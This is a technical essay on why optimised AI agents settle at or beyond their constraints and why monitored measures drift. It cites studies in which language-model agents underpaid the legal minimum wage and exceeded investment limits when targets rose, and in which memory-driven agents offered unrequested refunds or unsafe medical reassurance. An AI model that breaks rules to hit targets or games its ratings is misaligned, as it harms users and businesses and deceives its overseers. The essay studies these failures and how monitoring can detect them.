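| Best within a budget of 0.05 | 37.5% | 0.775 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Generous | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The optimised policy breaks the limit after the rise, as it would after a rise of any size. The cautious policy could have stayed within the limit after a rise of 150 percent. If the shop trains the agent with a planning budget of 0.04 while the true limit stays at 0.05, the agent remains within the true limit.

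Each percentage point of budget adds 2.5 percentage points of reward here, so keeping a margin of one point lowers the reward by 2.5 points. At 200 claims a day, that is five fewer resolved claims. The shop may consider this loss small, but it sees the loss every day and the benefit only when something goes wrong. After a year without problems, someone will probably propose using up the margin.

Some limits don't reduce the reward an agent can earn. If the budget were 0.12, the generous policy would leave 0.02 unused, and the agent would have no reason to use the rest. Optimisation pushes a system towards a limit only when the limit is an active constraint, meaning that it changes the best available policy. The shop can test for this by relaxing the limit slightly in a simulation and retraining the agent. If the reward stays the same, the constraint is inactive. It may become active later,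 for instance if a more capable model finds a profitable use for the unused budget.

### How near the limit trained policies settle

The theorem describes the best permitted policy, which training may not find. Fan and colleagues point out that the result applies to a neural network only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one overall. Even then, training can get stuck on a worse policy.

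Many methods finish close to the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve training methods on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. One of the twelve, a common method called PPO-Lagrangian, raises the penalty on cost while the policy is over the limit and lowers it while the policy is under. Over the last 100 rounds of training, its typical cost was between 22.0 and 26.8 on eight tasks and 30.5 on the ninth, which put it over the limit on four of the nine. The paper's own method, also called CSPO, settled between 23.4 and 24.4 on all four navigation tasks.

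Policies this close to a limit also cross it often while they train. On one navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 112 violations per run of 500 training rounds, and CSPO averaged 66. Once over the limit, PPO-Lagrangian took about seven rounds to get back under it, and CSPO took about three. These crossings happened in simulation while the policies were still changing, so the counts don't measure how often a finished policy would cross the limit.

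Other results in the same comparison were well inside the limit. A method called EPO settled between 10.9 and 19.2 on the five running or swimming tasks. On the humanoid task, CSPO earned the highest reward of any method that met the limit, although it used only 18 of the 25 points. A policy can therefore leave some of its budget unused without earning less reward than the alternatives that training can find.

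Fan and colleagues report that standard gradient methods, which improve a policy in many small steps, often stop inside the limit. In their own test on a single navigation task, two such methods did so. The team treats the unused budget as waste and designed a method that pulls the policy towards the limit from either side. This method earned more reward than the other two. They also prove that a small move towards the limit gains reward only where changes that use more of the budget also raise reward.

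This is good evidence that not every trained system sits exactly on its boundary. However, the unused budget is unreliable, because it may disappear when an operator switches to a better training method, even if the limits stay the same.

### Bad runs behind a good average

A budget for average cost does not cap the cost of any single run. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far the worst runs can exceed such a budget, using simulated robots with a budget of 25 per run. They ran each finished policy 100 times and averaged the ten highest costs, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Across five standard methods and three navigation tasks, CVaR was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

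Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the headline figures exaggerate what an average limit permits when a system meets it. Two policies that stayed within the budget on average provide cleaner evidence. One averaged 19 points per run, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. The other, on a different task, averaged 20, and its worst tenth averaged 204. Neither accomplished much of its task.

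The study also shows how much measured compliance depends on the method of measurement. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 55 points on a navigation task, compared with 22 on a similar task in the tests by Belouadah and colleagues. Tetteh and Fleming trained for a tenth as many steps and tested finished policies without the random variation in actions used in training. Either difference might explain part of the gap. An operator who looks only at costs recorded during training could badly misjudge the deployed policy.

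### Choosing a policy by a noisy estimate

Optimisation also favours policies whose risk the designers have underestimated. Suppose the shop tests ten versions of its agent, each on 500 different claims, and rejects any version that pays wrongly on more than 25 of them (5 percent). If every version actually has an error rate of 6 percent, all ten should fail. But each has about a 20 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 89 percent.

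The more versions the shop tries, the more likely it is to approve a bad one. The problem gets worse when riskier versions also earn more, because the top earner among the versions that appear to comply is then more likely to be one whose test happened to miss some of its errors.

A second test on fresh claims corrects much of this, because the winning version's luck doesn't carry over. A version with a true rate of 6 percent would fail the new test four times out of five. But if the shop keeps generating new versions until one passes both tests, it will recreate the original problem.

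Training involves the same kind of selection on a much larger scale, since each small update relies on an estimate of the constrained quantity. Sabal Bermúdez, del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2023), in *Distributional Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Optimization*, note that maximising reward usually leads an agent to the edge of what its constraints allow. They report that approximation errors in Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method, in practice produce policies that break the limit. The same errors would have been harmless if the agent had been operating far inside the limit.

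### Organisations under pressure

People drift towards limits as well. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Together, these pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. Rasmussen compared the everyday variation in how people work to the random movement of gas molecules. This variation gives people many chances to find shortcuts that save time or money.

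Unlike the policy in the theorem, which has a known budget, Rasmussen's workers often can't see where their boundary is. A hazardous plant or ship has several layers of protection, so neglecting one has no visible effect. How close a worker is to an accident then depends on what people in other departments have already neglected. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People responsible for the vessel, the harbour, cargo, passengers and schedules had each tried to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see the combined risk. Teams may also come to regard each shortcut as normal. The next section covers this process, known as normalisation of deviance.

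Rasmussen's model explains particular disasters persuasively, but he supported it mainly with accident investigations, which leave out organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed away from the boundary. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which the assumed pressures produce the predicted drift. This shows that the idea is coherent, but it can't show how common the drift is in real organisations.

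Besides moving a system closer to the boundary, pressure may make it perform worse there. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* contrasts Rasmussen's view with that of David Woods, another safety researcher. For Woods, pressure to be faster and cheaper makes a system brittle, so that it performs badly as it nears its limits. A company should therefore record how close its system usually gets to a limit and also test how it behaves there. A refund agent at 4.9 percent is less worrying if its errors increase slowly under strain than if they suddenly double.

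### Language-model agents with performance targets

Several recent experiments put language-model agents under pressure to perform. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in economic jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. Violations were most common where the agent's goal pushed directly against a limit. For seven of the models, the average violation rate was 35.3 percent in the wage-setting job, which has a legal minimum wage, and 46.2 percent in an online selling job, which has a price ceiling.

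The investment job had a limit on how much an agent could put into one asset. When a user explicitly asked the agents to exceed it, none of the eight models did. When the agents had only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90 percent of the cases in which they acted. A safety test made up only of improper requests would have missed these violations.

In a longer experiment, the agents worked for 30 periods and remembered earlier ones. Their target rose every ten periods, while agents in a control group kept the original target. All eight models obeyed the investment limit for the first ten periods. The target then rose above what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5 percent. The control group had no violations. In the wage job, the final target was 2,200 yuan and the legal minimum was 2,320. Five models paid less than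 the minimum in at least some of the last ten periods, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did.

The comparison with the control group is strong evidence that the rising targets caused the violations, but much weaker evidence of boundary-hugging. These agents went over the limit, whereas an optimal policy in a CMDP stops at it. Nobody had trained them on this job with a cost budget, and they learned of the target from written instructions. Once they could no longer meet the target within the rule, they had to give up one or the other, so the experiment measured which one they gave up. The change was also abrupt, partly because the targets rose in steps. An operator who waits for a gradual approach to the limit may get no warning from such an agent.

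*EAIR* (2026) includes a test that resembles the refund shop. Agents could approve payments of up to $20 themselves, and total payments were capped at $40 per quarter. Payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 simulated quarters, and in 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each permitted. Quarterly totals averaged $62.83 under mild pressure to meet performance targets and $71.96 under strong pressure. Stronger pressure seems to have made the overspending somewhat worse, but the main failure was that individually permitted payments added up, and the average total was already far over the cap under mild pressure.

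Agents can also fail under pressure that has little to do with reward. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools reduced how often agents met their constraints. A profit motive alone need not lead to misconduct. *CoffeeBench* (2026) found no misconduct among agents that ran competing coffee businesses and tried to maximise their income, and no agent messaged its direct rival.

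The theorem is therefore a sound guide to agents that developers train against a cost budget. When an agent only reads its target in a prompt, it is more urgent to check whether the agent can reach that target without breaking a rule.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to set a planning budget below the true limit, as in the refund example. How far below should depend on how uncertain the costs are. If the shop thinks costs could rise by a fifth, it can divide the true limit by 1.2, which gives a planning budget of about 0.042 and a reward of about 0.754. To allow for costs doubling, it would need a planning budget of 0.025, and the reward would fall to about 0.71.

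The shop can use a smaller safety margin if it measures the error rate more precisely. When it tests one version of the agent on 500 claims, it must find no more than 16 errors, or 3.2 percent, to be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 5 percent. With 2,000 claims, the limit rises to 83 errors, or about 4.2 percent. If the true rates match these results, the agent's reward is 0.73 in the first case and about 0.754 in the second, so checking another 1,500 claims gains the shop almost five resolved claims a day. This margin covers only chance variation in the test, so the shop needs a further allowance for changed conditions.

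Sabal Bermúdez and colleagues account for uncertainty during training by estimating a distribution of possible costs. When the estimate indicates with confidence that the policy is within the limit, their method treats the remaining room as up to 15 percent smaller than it appears, which discourages large and risky updates. In a simulated supply chain, the policy met its limit reliably by the end of training, and rewards varied much less between runs than with Constrained Policy Optimization. However, the policy still finished at the limit. The method makes training safer near the boundary, but an operator who wants room for later surprises has to add it separately.

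Rasmussen doubted that margins last, arguing that people adapt to extra room by using it. His examples were radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars. He preferred to make the real boundary visible and let people practise working near it. If training keeps a policy out of the margin, the policy can't use it up, but its owners still can. The shop should therefore record why it chose 0.04, so that a later manager doesn't mistake the margin for waste.

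Another approach is a penalty that starts before the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, subtract from the reward a penalty that depends on *x*, the cost minus the limit:

$$\text{penalty}(x)=\eta\times\begin{cases} x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ \alpha\left(e^{x/\alpha}-1\right) & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

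The penalty is negative inside the limit, so it acts as a bonus for staying below it. The bonus grows quickly just inside the limit and then levels off, so the agent has little reason to be extremely cautious. The designer chooses η, which sets the penalty's overall strength, and α, which sets how far inside the limit its effect reaches.

In the refund example, each unit of extra cost earns 2.5 units of reward. With η set to 5, the agent stops where the penalty also rises by 2.5 per unit of cost, which is about 0.69α below the limit. If α is 0.02, the cost settles at about 0.036 and the reward at 0.74. If α is 0.01, they settle at about 0.043 and 0.758, and a 20% rise in costs would take the agent just over the limit. The penalty in this example moves the best policy inside the limit, as the shop wants, although Hazra and colleagues state that a strong enough penalty leaves the best policy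 unchanged.

The drawback is that the margin depends on how much reward the agent can earn per unit of cost, which the designer may not know. If a new model could earn 5 units of reward per unit of cost, the margin would vanish, whereas a planning budget of 0.04 would stay the same. In experiments by Hazra and colleagues on two simulated running tasks, a low α of 0.1 led to higher rewards but frequent violations. A value of 0.5 worked best, and higher values did not make the policies much safer.

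Limits on tail risk address the bad runs that an average conceals, by requiring the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, rather than of all runs, to stay within the budget. The amount of reward this sacrifices varies enormously. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation tasks crowded with hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the reward fell almost to zero, and the worst tenth of runs still cost more than five times the budget. On three of four tasks where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit, their own method kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run. On one of these, it also earned more than twice the reward of a standard method.

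They suggest that the important factor is how often a policy can complete a run that is both safe and productive. In one running task, all of their policy's runs were safe, and most earned a high reward. In one navigation task, only 7 percent were both safe and productive. The tasks differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but designers could usefully check how often runs are both safe and productive before adding a tail limit. Lower planning budgets also produced safe worst runs on some running tasks, although the researchers tried this with only one training run each.

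A tail limit does not prevent boundary-hugging. If the average for the worst tenth of runs is below the limit, the agent can again mix in a little of a more rewarding policy, keeping the change small enough to stay within the limit. The best policy will therefore reach the tail limit too, so this limit also needs a margin.

Designers can also optimise less. Stopping training early may leave some budget unused, but nobody knows in advance how much. Setting a reward that is good enough and then minimising cost is more predictable. The shop could ask for the policy with the fewest wrong payments that still resolves 75 percent of claims. At first, this gives the same mixture of the cautious and generous policies as a planning budget of 0.04, but the results differ once the agent improves. Suppose a new model adds 0.05 to the reward of both policies. With the planning budget, the shop resolves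 80 percent of claims and still pays wrongly on 4 percent. With the fixed target, it resolves 75 percent and pays wrongly on only 2 percent, so the improvement makes the agent safer. However, the target has to be achievable within the limits. In the investment job, most of the models that Ling and colleagues tested stopped complying reliably as soon as the target could not be met within them.

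## Outcome drift: when the monitored numbers change their meaning

In January, the refund agent resolves 90 percent of tickets without a reopening within seven days, and 95 percent of those customers are satisfied. In December, it still resolves 90 percent by the same measure, but only 70 percent of those customers are satisfied. The share of all tickets that are resolved and leave the customer satisfied has fallen from 85.5 to 63 percent, which is 450 fewer a day, and no alarm has gone off.

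This is outcome drift, a gradual change in the relation between a monitored measurement and the thing it stands for, while the measurement itself stays within its limits. If *M* means that a ticket counts as resolved and *G* that the customer is satisfied, then

$$P(M \text{ and } G) = P(M) \times P(G \mid M)$$

*P*(*M*) × *P*(*G*|*M*) is 0.90 × 0.95 in January and 0.90 × 0.70 in December. The monitor records only *P*(*M*), so its score stays the same however far *P*(*G*|*M*) falls.

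A change in inputs can produce the same figures as outcome drift. Suppose customers are satisfied with 98 percent of resolved delivery complaints and 58 percent of resolved claims for damaged goods. If delivery complaints drop from 92.5 to 30 percent of resolved tickets, the overall satisfied share falls from 95 to 70 percent, even though the score is still as reliable for each kind of ticket. The shop can tell the two apart by comparing tickets of the same kind, because outcome drift lowers the satisfied share among those too.

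A measure can also be poor from the start. If only 70 percent of the customers had been satisfied on the first day, the shop would have had a specification gap. A check before launch could have found that gap, but a measure that drifts later would pass the same check.

### How optimisation weakens a measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

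| Variant | What happens | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for the score's errors | The shop picks a version whose soothing tone makes unhappy customers less likely to reopen tickets |
| Extremal | Selection moves the system to a range where the old relation no longer holds | Better answers cut reopenings from 10 to 5 percent, but only discouraging complaints cuts them to 1 percent |
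| Causal | Somebody changes the score, or something that links it to the goal, and so breaks the link | The shop hides the button that reopens a ticket |
| Adversarial | People or systems with other goals exploit the score | Staff with a bonus for few reopenings log returning customers as new cases |

The regressional variant is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. In the simplest model, the score is the true quality plus a random error. If quality and error vary equally across versions of the agent, a version that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. A second test would reveal which versions were merely lucky, but it would not reveal the effect of the soothing tone, because that lowers reopenings every time.

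The damage depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is very weak if errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, a higher score can go with a lower true value among the top scores. Hiding the button might cut reopenings by more than any real improvement could, and a search over many possible changes would then rank such tricks highest.

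Extremal failures are hard to foresee because the early data don't cover the range where they occur. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. Its readings may match wind damage well in ordinary weather but poorly in a storm.

A weaker link is not always harmful. If clear messages make customers happier and reduce reopenings, an agent that makes every message clear improves both. The remaining differences in the score then come mostly from other causes, so further optimisation may gain little or do harm.

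### Agents that learn from their ratings

An agent that remembers which actions earned good ratings can make those ratings a less reliable measure of its performance, even without retraining. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a memory of past actions and users' reactions, followed by a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that resembled past successes but worked against the user or the business. One service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

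The team wrote the memories by hand, so the 60 percent figure measures how susceptible the models were, not how often the problem occurs in practice. Simulated conversations, in which the agent built up its own memory, gave similar results. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of failure, includes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them to customers who signed for delivery. Those customers would probably be pleased, so a satisfaction score might rise.

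Evidence about long periods of operation is much thinner. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42 percent reduction in task success and 3.2 times as much human intervention, but both figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, report that the simulation covered 847 workflows and that decline typically began after 73 interactions. A decline in measured success is easier to catch than outcome drift, because a dashboard would show it. None of these studies followed a working agent for months while checking its score against the true outcome.

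### When a system changes the outcomes used to judge it

A warning system that works prevents the events it predicts. Stanford Hospital uses a score that estimates a patient's risk of needing a rapid response team or intensive care, suffering a cardiopulmonary arrest, or dying. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the system recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. At 65 out of 100, it alerts the patient's nurse and physician, who meet and work through a checklist. Such a system can undermine its own record as follows:

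1. The model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate.
2. Staff respond to the alert, and the patient recovers.
3. The hospital's data now contain an alert with no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm.
4. The model's measured accuracy falls, although it assesses patients as well as before.
5. If the hospital retrains the model on these data, the new version learns that the same warning signs are harmless and stops raising alerts.

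*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses what happens when a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions gets a new model each year. Doctors might, for instance, reduce a high-risk patient's drug dose and so keep the patient out of hospital. The next model then underestimates the risk for similar patients.

An alert can also be wrongly counted as correct. Stanford's definition of deterioration includes rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, which are decisions by staff. If an alert prompts an early transfer, it counts as correct even if the patient would not have got worse.

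The distortion can be large. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of deteriorating patients that it caught was off by about 40 percent of the true value, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65 percent. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a model because its alerts led to treatment that saved patients, which made the model look less accurate.

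A harmful model can also look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinic that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the clinic stops treating them, although radiotherapy helps them most.

In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 percent of these survive six months. Of the others, 50 percent survive with treatment and 30 percent without it. The new policy withholds treatment from this second group, which lowers overall survival from 60 to 50 percent. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. This rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment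 widens the gap in survival between the two groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting where the clinic previously treated everyone alike and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. They also show that if the predicted probabilities match the actual rates both before and after the clinic adopts the model, the model has not changed any outcomes. Stable accuracy is therefore a poor goal for a system that is supposed to change outcomes.

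Results from working hospitals are hard to interpret for this reason. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that most post-launch studies did not report live performance. Of the three that did, performance fell markedly in two and improved in one. The declines could mean that the models had become worse, that staff had prevented some of the predicted cases, or both.

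The refund shop could make the same mistake with fraud. If its agent holds suspicious claims for inspection, some thieves will give up. The shop then has records of suspicious claims with no confirmed fraud, and a new version of the agent trained on those records will learn to pay such claims.

### When people change how they report

A monitored number may depend on people who now have reasons to report differently. Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, provide unusually clear evidence because they compared billing codes with laboratory results, which did not depend on how anyone filled in a form. They studied 191,695 hospital stays with suspected infection at two Boston hospitals between 2005 and 2013. For kidney failure, they compared the codes with a fixed threshold for the rise in creatinine, a waste product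 that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

| Kidney failure in patients with suspected infection | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a billing code, per 10,000 hospital stays | 322 | 547 |
| Stays that met the laboratory standard, per 10,000 | 354 | 260 |
| Share of laboratory cases that had a code | 59.3% | 87.5% |
| Share of coded cases that met the laboratory standard | 65.2% | 41.5% |

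Codes for kidney failure rose by 70 percent, while laboratory results showed no increase. Doctors and coders were identifying more of the real cases, but they were also coding milder ones. Rhee and colleagues think that the desire for better records and the higher payments for sicker patients both contributed. Many of the additional codes may have described real illness that was too mild to meet the deliberately strict laboratory standard, so each code may have been defensible even though the trend was misleading.

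The change also made care look better than it was, because adding milder cases to a group lowers its death rate even if no more patients survive. The death rate fell from 17.9 to 14.7 percent among patients with a code for failure of any organ, but only from 14.1 to 13.8 percent among patients who met the laboratory and treatment criteria.

Reporting can also hide a problem's growth, so a correction that assumes it always inflates the problem won't work. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that sepsis rose by 2.8 percent a year between 2009 and 2018 according to clinical records, but fell by 2.9 and 4.0 percent a year according to two measures based on codes.

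The shop's customers report too, by reopening tickets. If they learn that reopening a ticket only brings the same answer again, some will ask their bank to reverse the payment and others will shop elsewhere, and the agent's score will improve because fewer tickets are reopened.

### When reviewers get used to warning signs

Some monitored numbers depend on a person's judgement of what is abnormal. Suppose the shop's staff inspect a sample of refunds and mark the unacceptable ones. In January they mark a $90 refund without a photograph as unacceptable. By December they have seen hundreds of such refunds cause no trouble, and they accept them. The share they mark as unacceptable stays at 2 percent while the agent becomes more careless.

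The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design called for no joint failures. *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts that the O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 previous flights. Engineers tracked the damage, but no accident followed, and people at NASA came to regard it as normal. Managers approved waivers that let flights continue, and the O-rings failed completely when Challenger launched on an unusually cold day.

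The earlier flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if the risk had been the same on every launch, 24 flights without a disaster would be consistent with a risk of up to 12 percent per launch, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The damage was better evidence, but it looked less important after each safe landing.

The organisational theorist Scott Snook described a related process, practical drift, as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He studied a 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Practical drift changes what people do, rather than how they judge a warning, as normalisation of deviance does. It can alter the meaning of a record even if nobody lies. A tick beside "identity checked" may at first mean that a clerk phoned the customer, and a year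 later that the clerk glanced at the name.

Rasmussen's model of pressure towards the safety boundary helps explain why practice drifts, and Vaughan's account explains why the people involved may not find this alarming. But critics doubt that drift explains accidents as well as it seems to. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the departures that fit it. Erik Hollnagel adds that variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", through which they learn to handle situations the procedures did not anticipate.

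The objection is strong. Suppose that 80 of 100 crews routinely skip a check and that skipping it has no effect on safety. If ten crews have accidents, investigators will find that about eight of them skipped the check, and may well blame the accidents on that. To show that the check matters, they would have to compare these crews with crews that had no accident.

Challenger is better evidence than most cases because engineers had recorded the damage before the disaster and had a design standard to compare it with, though hindsight still affects how obvious the danger seems. The shop should treat a change in practice as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger. It can test its reviewers by mixing some of January's refunds, unlabelled, into December's sample. If the reviewers now approve refunds they once rejected, their standard has changed, though the new one may be better or worse.

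### Why dashboards and control charts miss the change

A control chart raises an alarm when a number moves further than chance would explain. With 2,000 tickets a day and a normal score of 90 percent, a standard chart raises one below about 88 or above about 92 percent. Another type, the cumulative sum chart, adds up small deviations to detect a slow decline.

Neither type helps if the score stays at 90 percent. The chart tests whether *P*(*M*) has changed, but the failure is in *P*(*G*|*M*), and the chart has no data about that. It is therefore just as likely to raise an alarm as when everything is fine. Collecting more tickets makes the estimate of the score more precise but adds no information about satisfaction.

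A chart of prediction errors has a different weakness, because the system may have changed the outcomes its predictions are checked against. Ansari and colleagues note that one cumulative sum method designed for clinical models becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which also increases the distortion of outcomes.

Marín and Chaudhary propose monitoring the agent's behaviour as well as its results. Their design compares the agent's recent pattern of tool calls and transaction outcomes with a reference pattern. This might reveal that the refund agent has begun to offer store credit far more often, but it would probably miss a change only among customers. Marín and Chaudhary leave testing to future work.

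### Random audits against the true outcome

The shop can detect the fall in satisfaction by checking a small random sample thoroughly. For example, staff could pick 30 resolved tickets each month, read each conversation, phone the customer and, if necessary, inspect the goods. They would raise an alarm if five or more customers were dissatisfied. If 95 percent of all customers are satisfied, the chance of a false alarm each month is about 1.6 percent, or roughly one every five years. If that share has fallen to 70 percent, the chance of an alarm each month is 97 percent.

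Thirty tickets are enough because the fall is so large, and the shop would need about the same number even if it handled millions. Smaller falls take many more tickets to detect. The same audit has only an 18 percent chance of raising an alarm when satisfaction has fallen to 90 percent, and a 48 percent chance when it has fallen to 85 percent. Detecting a fall to 90 percent as reliably as the audit detects a fall to 70 percent would take about 430 tickets. The shop can also combine the results of several months, but the warning would come later.

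The sample has to be random, and staff have to follow up with customers who don't answer. An optional survey is a poor substitute because differences in who replies can skew the result. If 40 percent of satisfied customers reply but only 10 percent of dissatisfied ones do, a true satisfaction rate of 70 percent will look like 90 percent.

Hospitals have found large errors by this kind of checking. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers who read patients' records found sepsis in 4.1 percent of hospital patients in 2019, while two methods based on billing codes found it in 1.0 and 1.4 percent. A single audit like this measures the gap between the codes and the illness, but finding out whether the gap is changing requires repeated audits to the same standard.

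### Untreated comparison groups

An audit can show what happened to a patient but not what would have happened without the alert. To find that out, a hospital can withhold the intervention from a randomly chosen group and judge the model on that group alone.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, describe such a trial at Michigan Medicine. The hospital already phoned some patients after discharge to prevent readmissions. It wanted to know whether a newer risk score, from the software company Epic, predicted readmission better than LACE, the score it was using. It randomly assigned 1,518 patients to receive a call or not, and recorded unplanned readmissions within 30 days. Only the patients who were not called could show how well either score predicted readmission without the intervention.

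Using those patients alone, the hospital would need a trial of more than 1,000 people, including 423 without a call, for an 80 percent chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage. Averaging in the results of patients who received a call would cut the trial to about 500 people but bias the answer. The researchers instead used the patients without a call to estimate each person's risk without one, and weighted the patients who received a call accordingly. Their method needed about 200 people, though it depends on how accurate those estimates are.

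Comparing outcomes over time is a weaker substitute. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* discusses a hospital study that ran a deterioration model silently for ten months and then with alerts for another ten. Deaths fell significantly among patients at the risk levels that triggered alerts, but they also fell among patients who triggered none. Staff training or closer attention to deteriorating patients may have caused some or all of the improvement.

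Withholding an alert becomes harder to justify as evidence of its benefit grows. Ansari and colleagues point out that once clinicians rely on a tool in standard care, patients without it may be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. It is also easier to justify withholding a phone call after discharge than a warning that a patient may be about to die.

One alternative is to compare patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be similar in most other ways. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this approach to models and thresholds that change over time. Patients still get every alert the ordinary rule would give, but the comparison provides good evidence only about patients near the threshold.

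Another is to correct the figures mathematically. Ansari and colleagues estimate the share of alerts that would have been correct if nobody had acted on them as

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

where *P*(*D*|*A*) is the share of alerted patients who deteriorate, *P*(*A*) is the share of all patients with an alert, and *CE* is the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. If 10 percent of patients have an alert, 20 percent of those deteriorate, and the alerts prevent one case per 100 patients, *CE* is −0.01 and the corrected share is 30 percent. The method worked well in simulations. In a real hospital it requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and no data can prove that researchers have accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients.

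The shop has an easier choice, because its comparison group can lose it money at no cost to customers. It could randomly select one in 50 of the small claims that its agent would otherwise hold as suspicious, pay them, and then investigate them. It should exclude cases such as stolen accounts, where a payment could hurt someone else.

### Measures that fail differently, and measures kept apart

Two measures are more useful than one if different things distort them. Hiding the reopen button improves the agent's score but doesn't stop customers from asking their banks to reverse payments. The shop should therefore track the gap between reopenings and reversed payments as well as each number. In the Boston hospitals, billing codes alone suggested an epidemic, and only their divergence from the laboratory results showed that coding had changed.

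Adding measures that share a weakness gives false reassurance. Reopened tickets, survey replies and complaints to staff all depend on customers who still think the shop is worth contacting. If customers give up, all three numbers may improve.

It also helps to count how often a system faces difficult conditions. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which is about keeping a system's risk at the level its approvers accepted, includes a count of aircraft taxiing at dusk on a wet runway in low visibility. A falling accident rate is weaker evidence of improved safety if the aircraft have also been avoiding such conditions.

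The shop can protect a measure by not optimising for it. For example, it would not train the agent on reversed payments, store them in the agent's memory or tie staff bonuses to them. This protects against tricks that an optimiser finds by trial and error, but the measure can still drift for other reasons, such as a bank making reversals harder to request.

Keeping a measure out of both training and selection is difficult. If managers reject every new version of the agent that does badly on reversed payments, they are selecting for that number too, and after enough versions the regressional effect will weaken it. The shop can slow this by using the withheld measure only to trigger an investigation. Withholding a measure gives up some information that could have improved the agent, so the shop might withhold an expensive one, such as the monthly audit, and train on cheaper ones.

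### A proposal for observing drift in software

Software updates can change what a monitored number measures without affecting customers. If engineers split one program into two, a counter that once covered all of the program's work may now cover half. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps such numbers comparable and measures movement towards declared limits, as in Rasmussen's account of drift.

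The monitor records which old components correspond to which new ones. It then tracks how work is divided among types of activity, how far this division has moved from a reference point, and in which direction it moved most recently. If the direction and the limits stay the same, the monitor can calculate which limit the system would reach first and how much more change that would take, but it does not predict when this would happen.

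In the main example, a program retries failed requests, and retries must not exceed half of all attempts. Two test runs each reached 100 first attempts and 20 retries, so retries made up 16.7 percent of attempts in both. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and had just risen to it in the other. An ordinary dashboard showing only the current share would make the two runs look the same.

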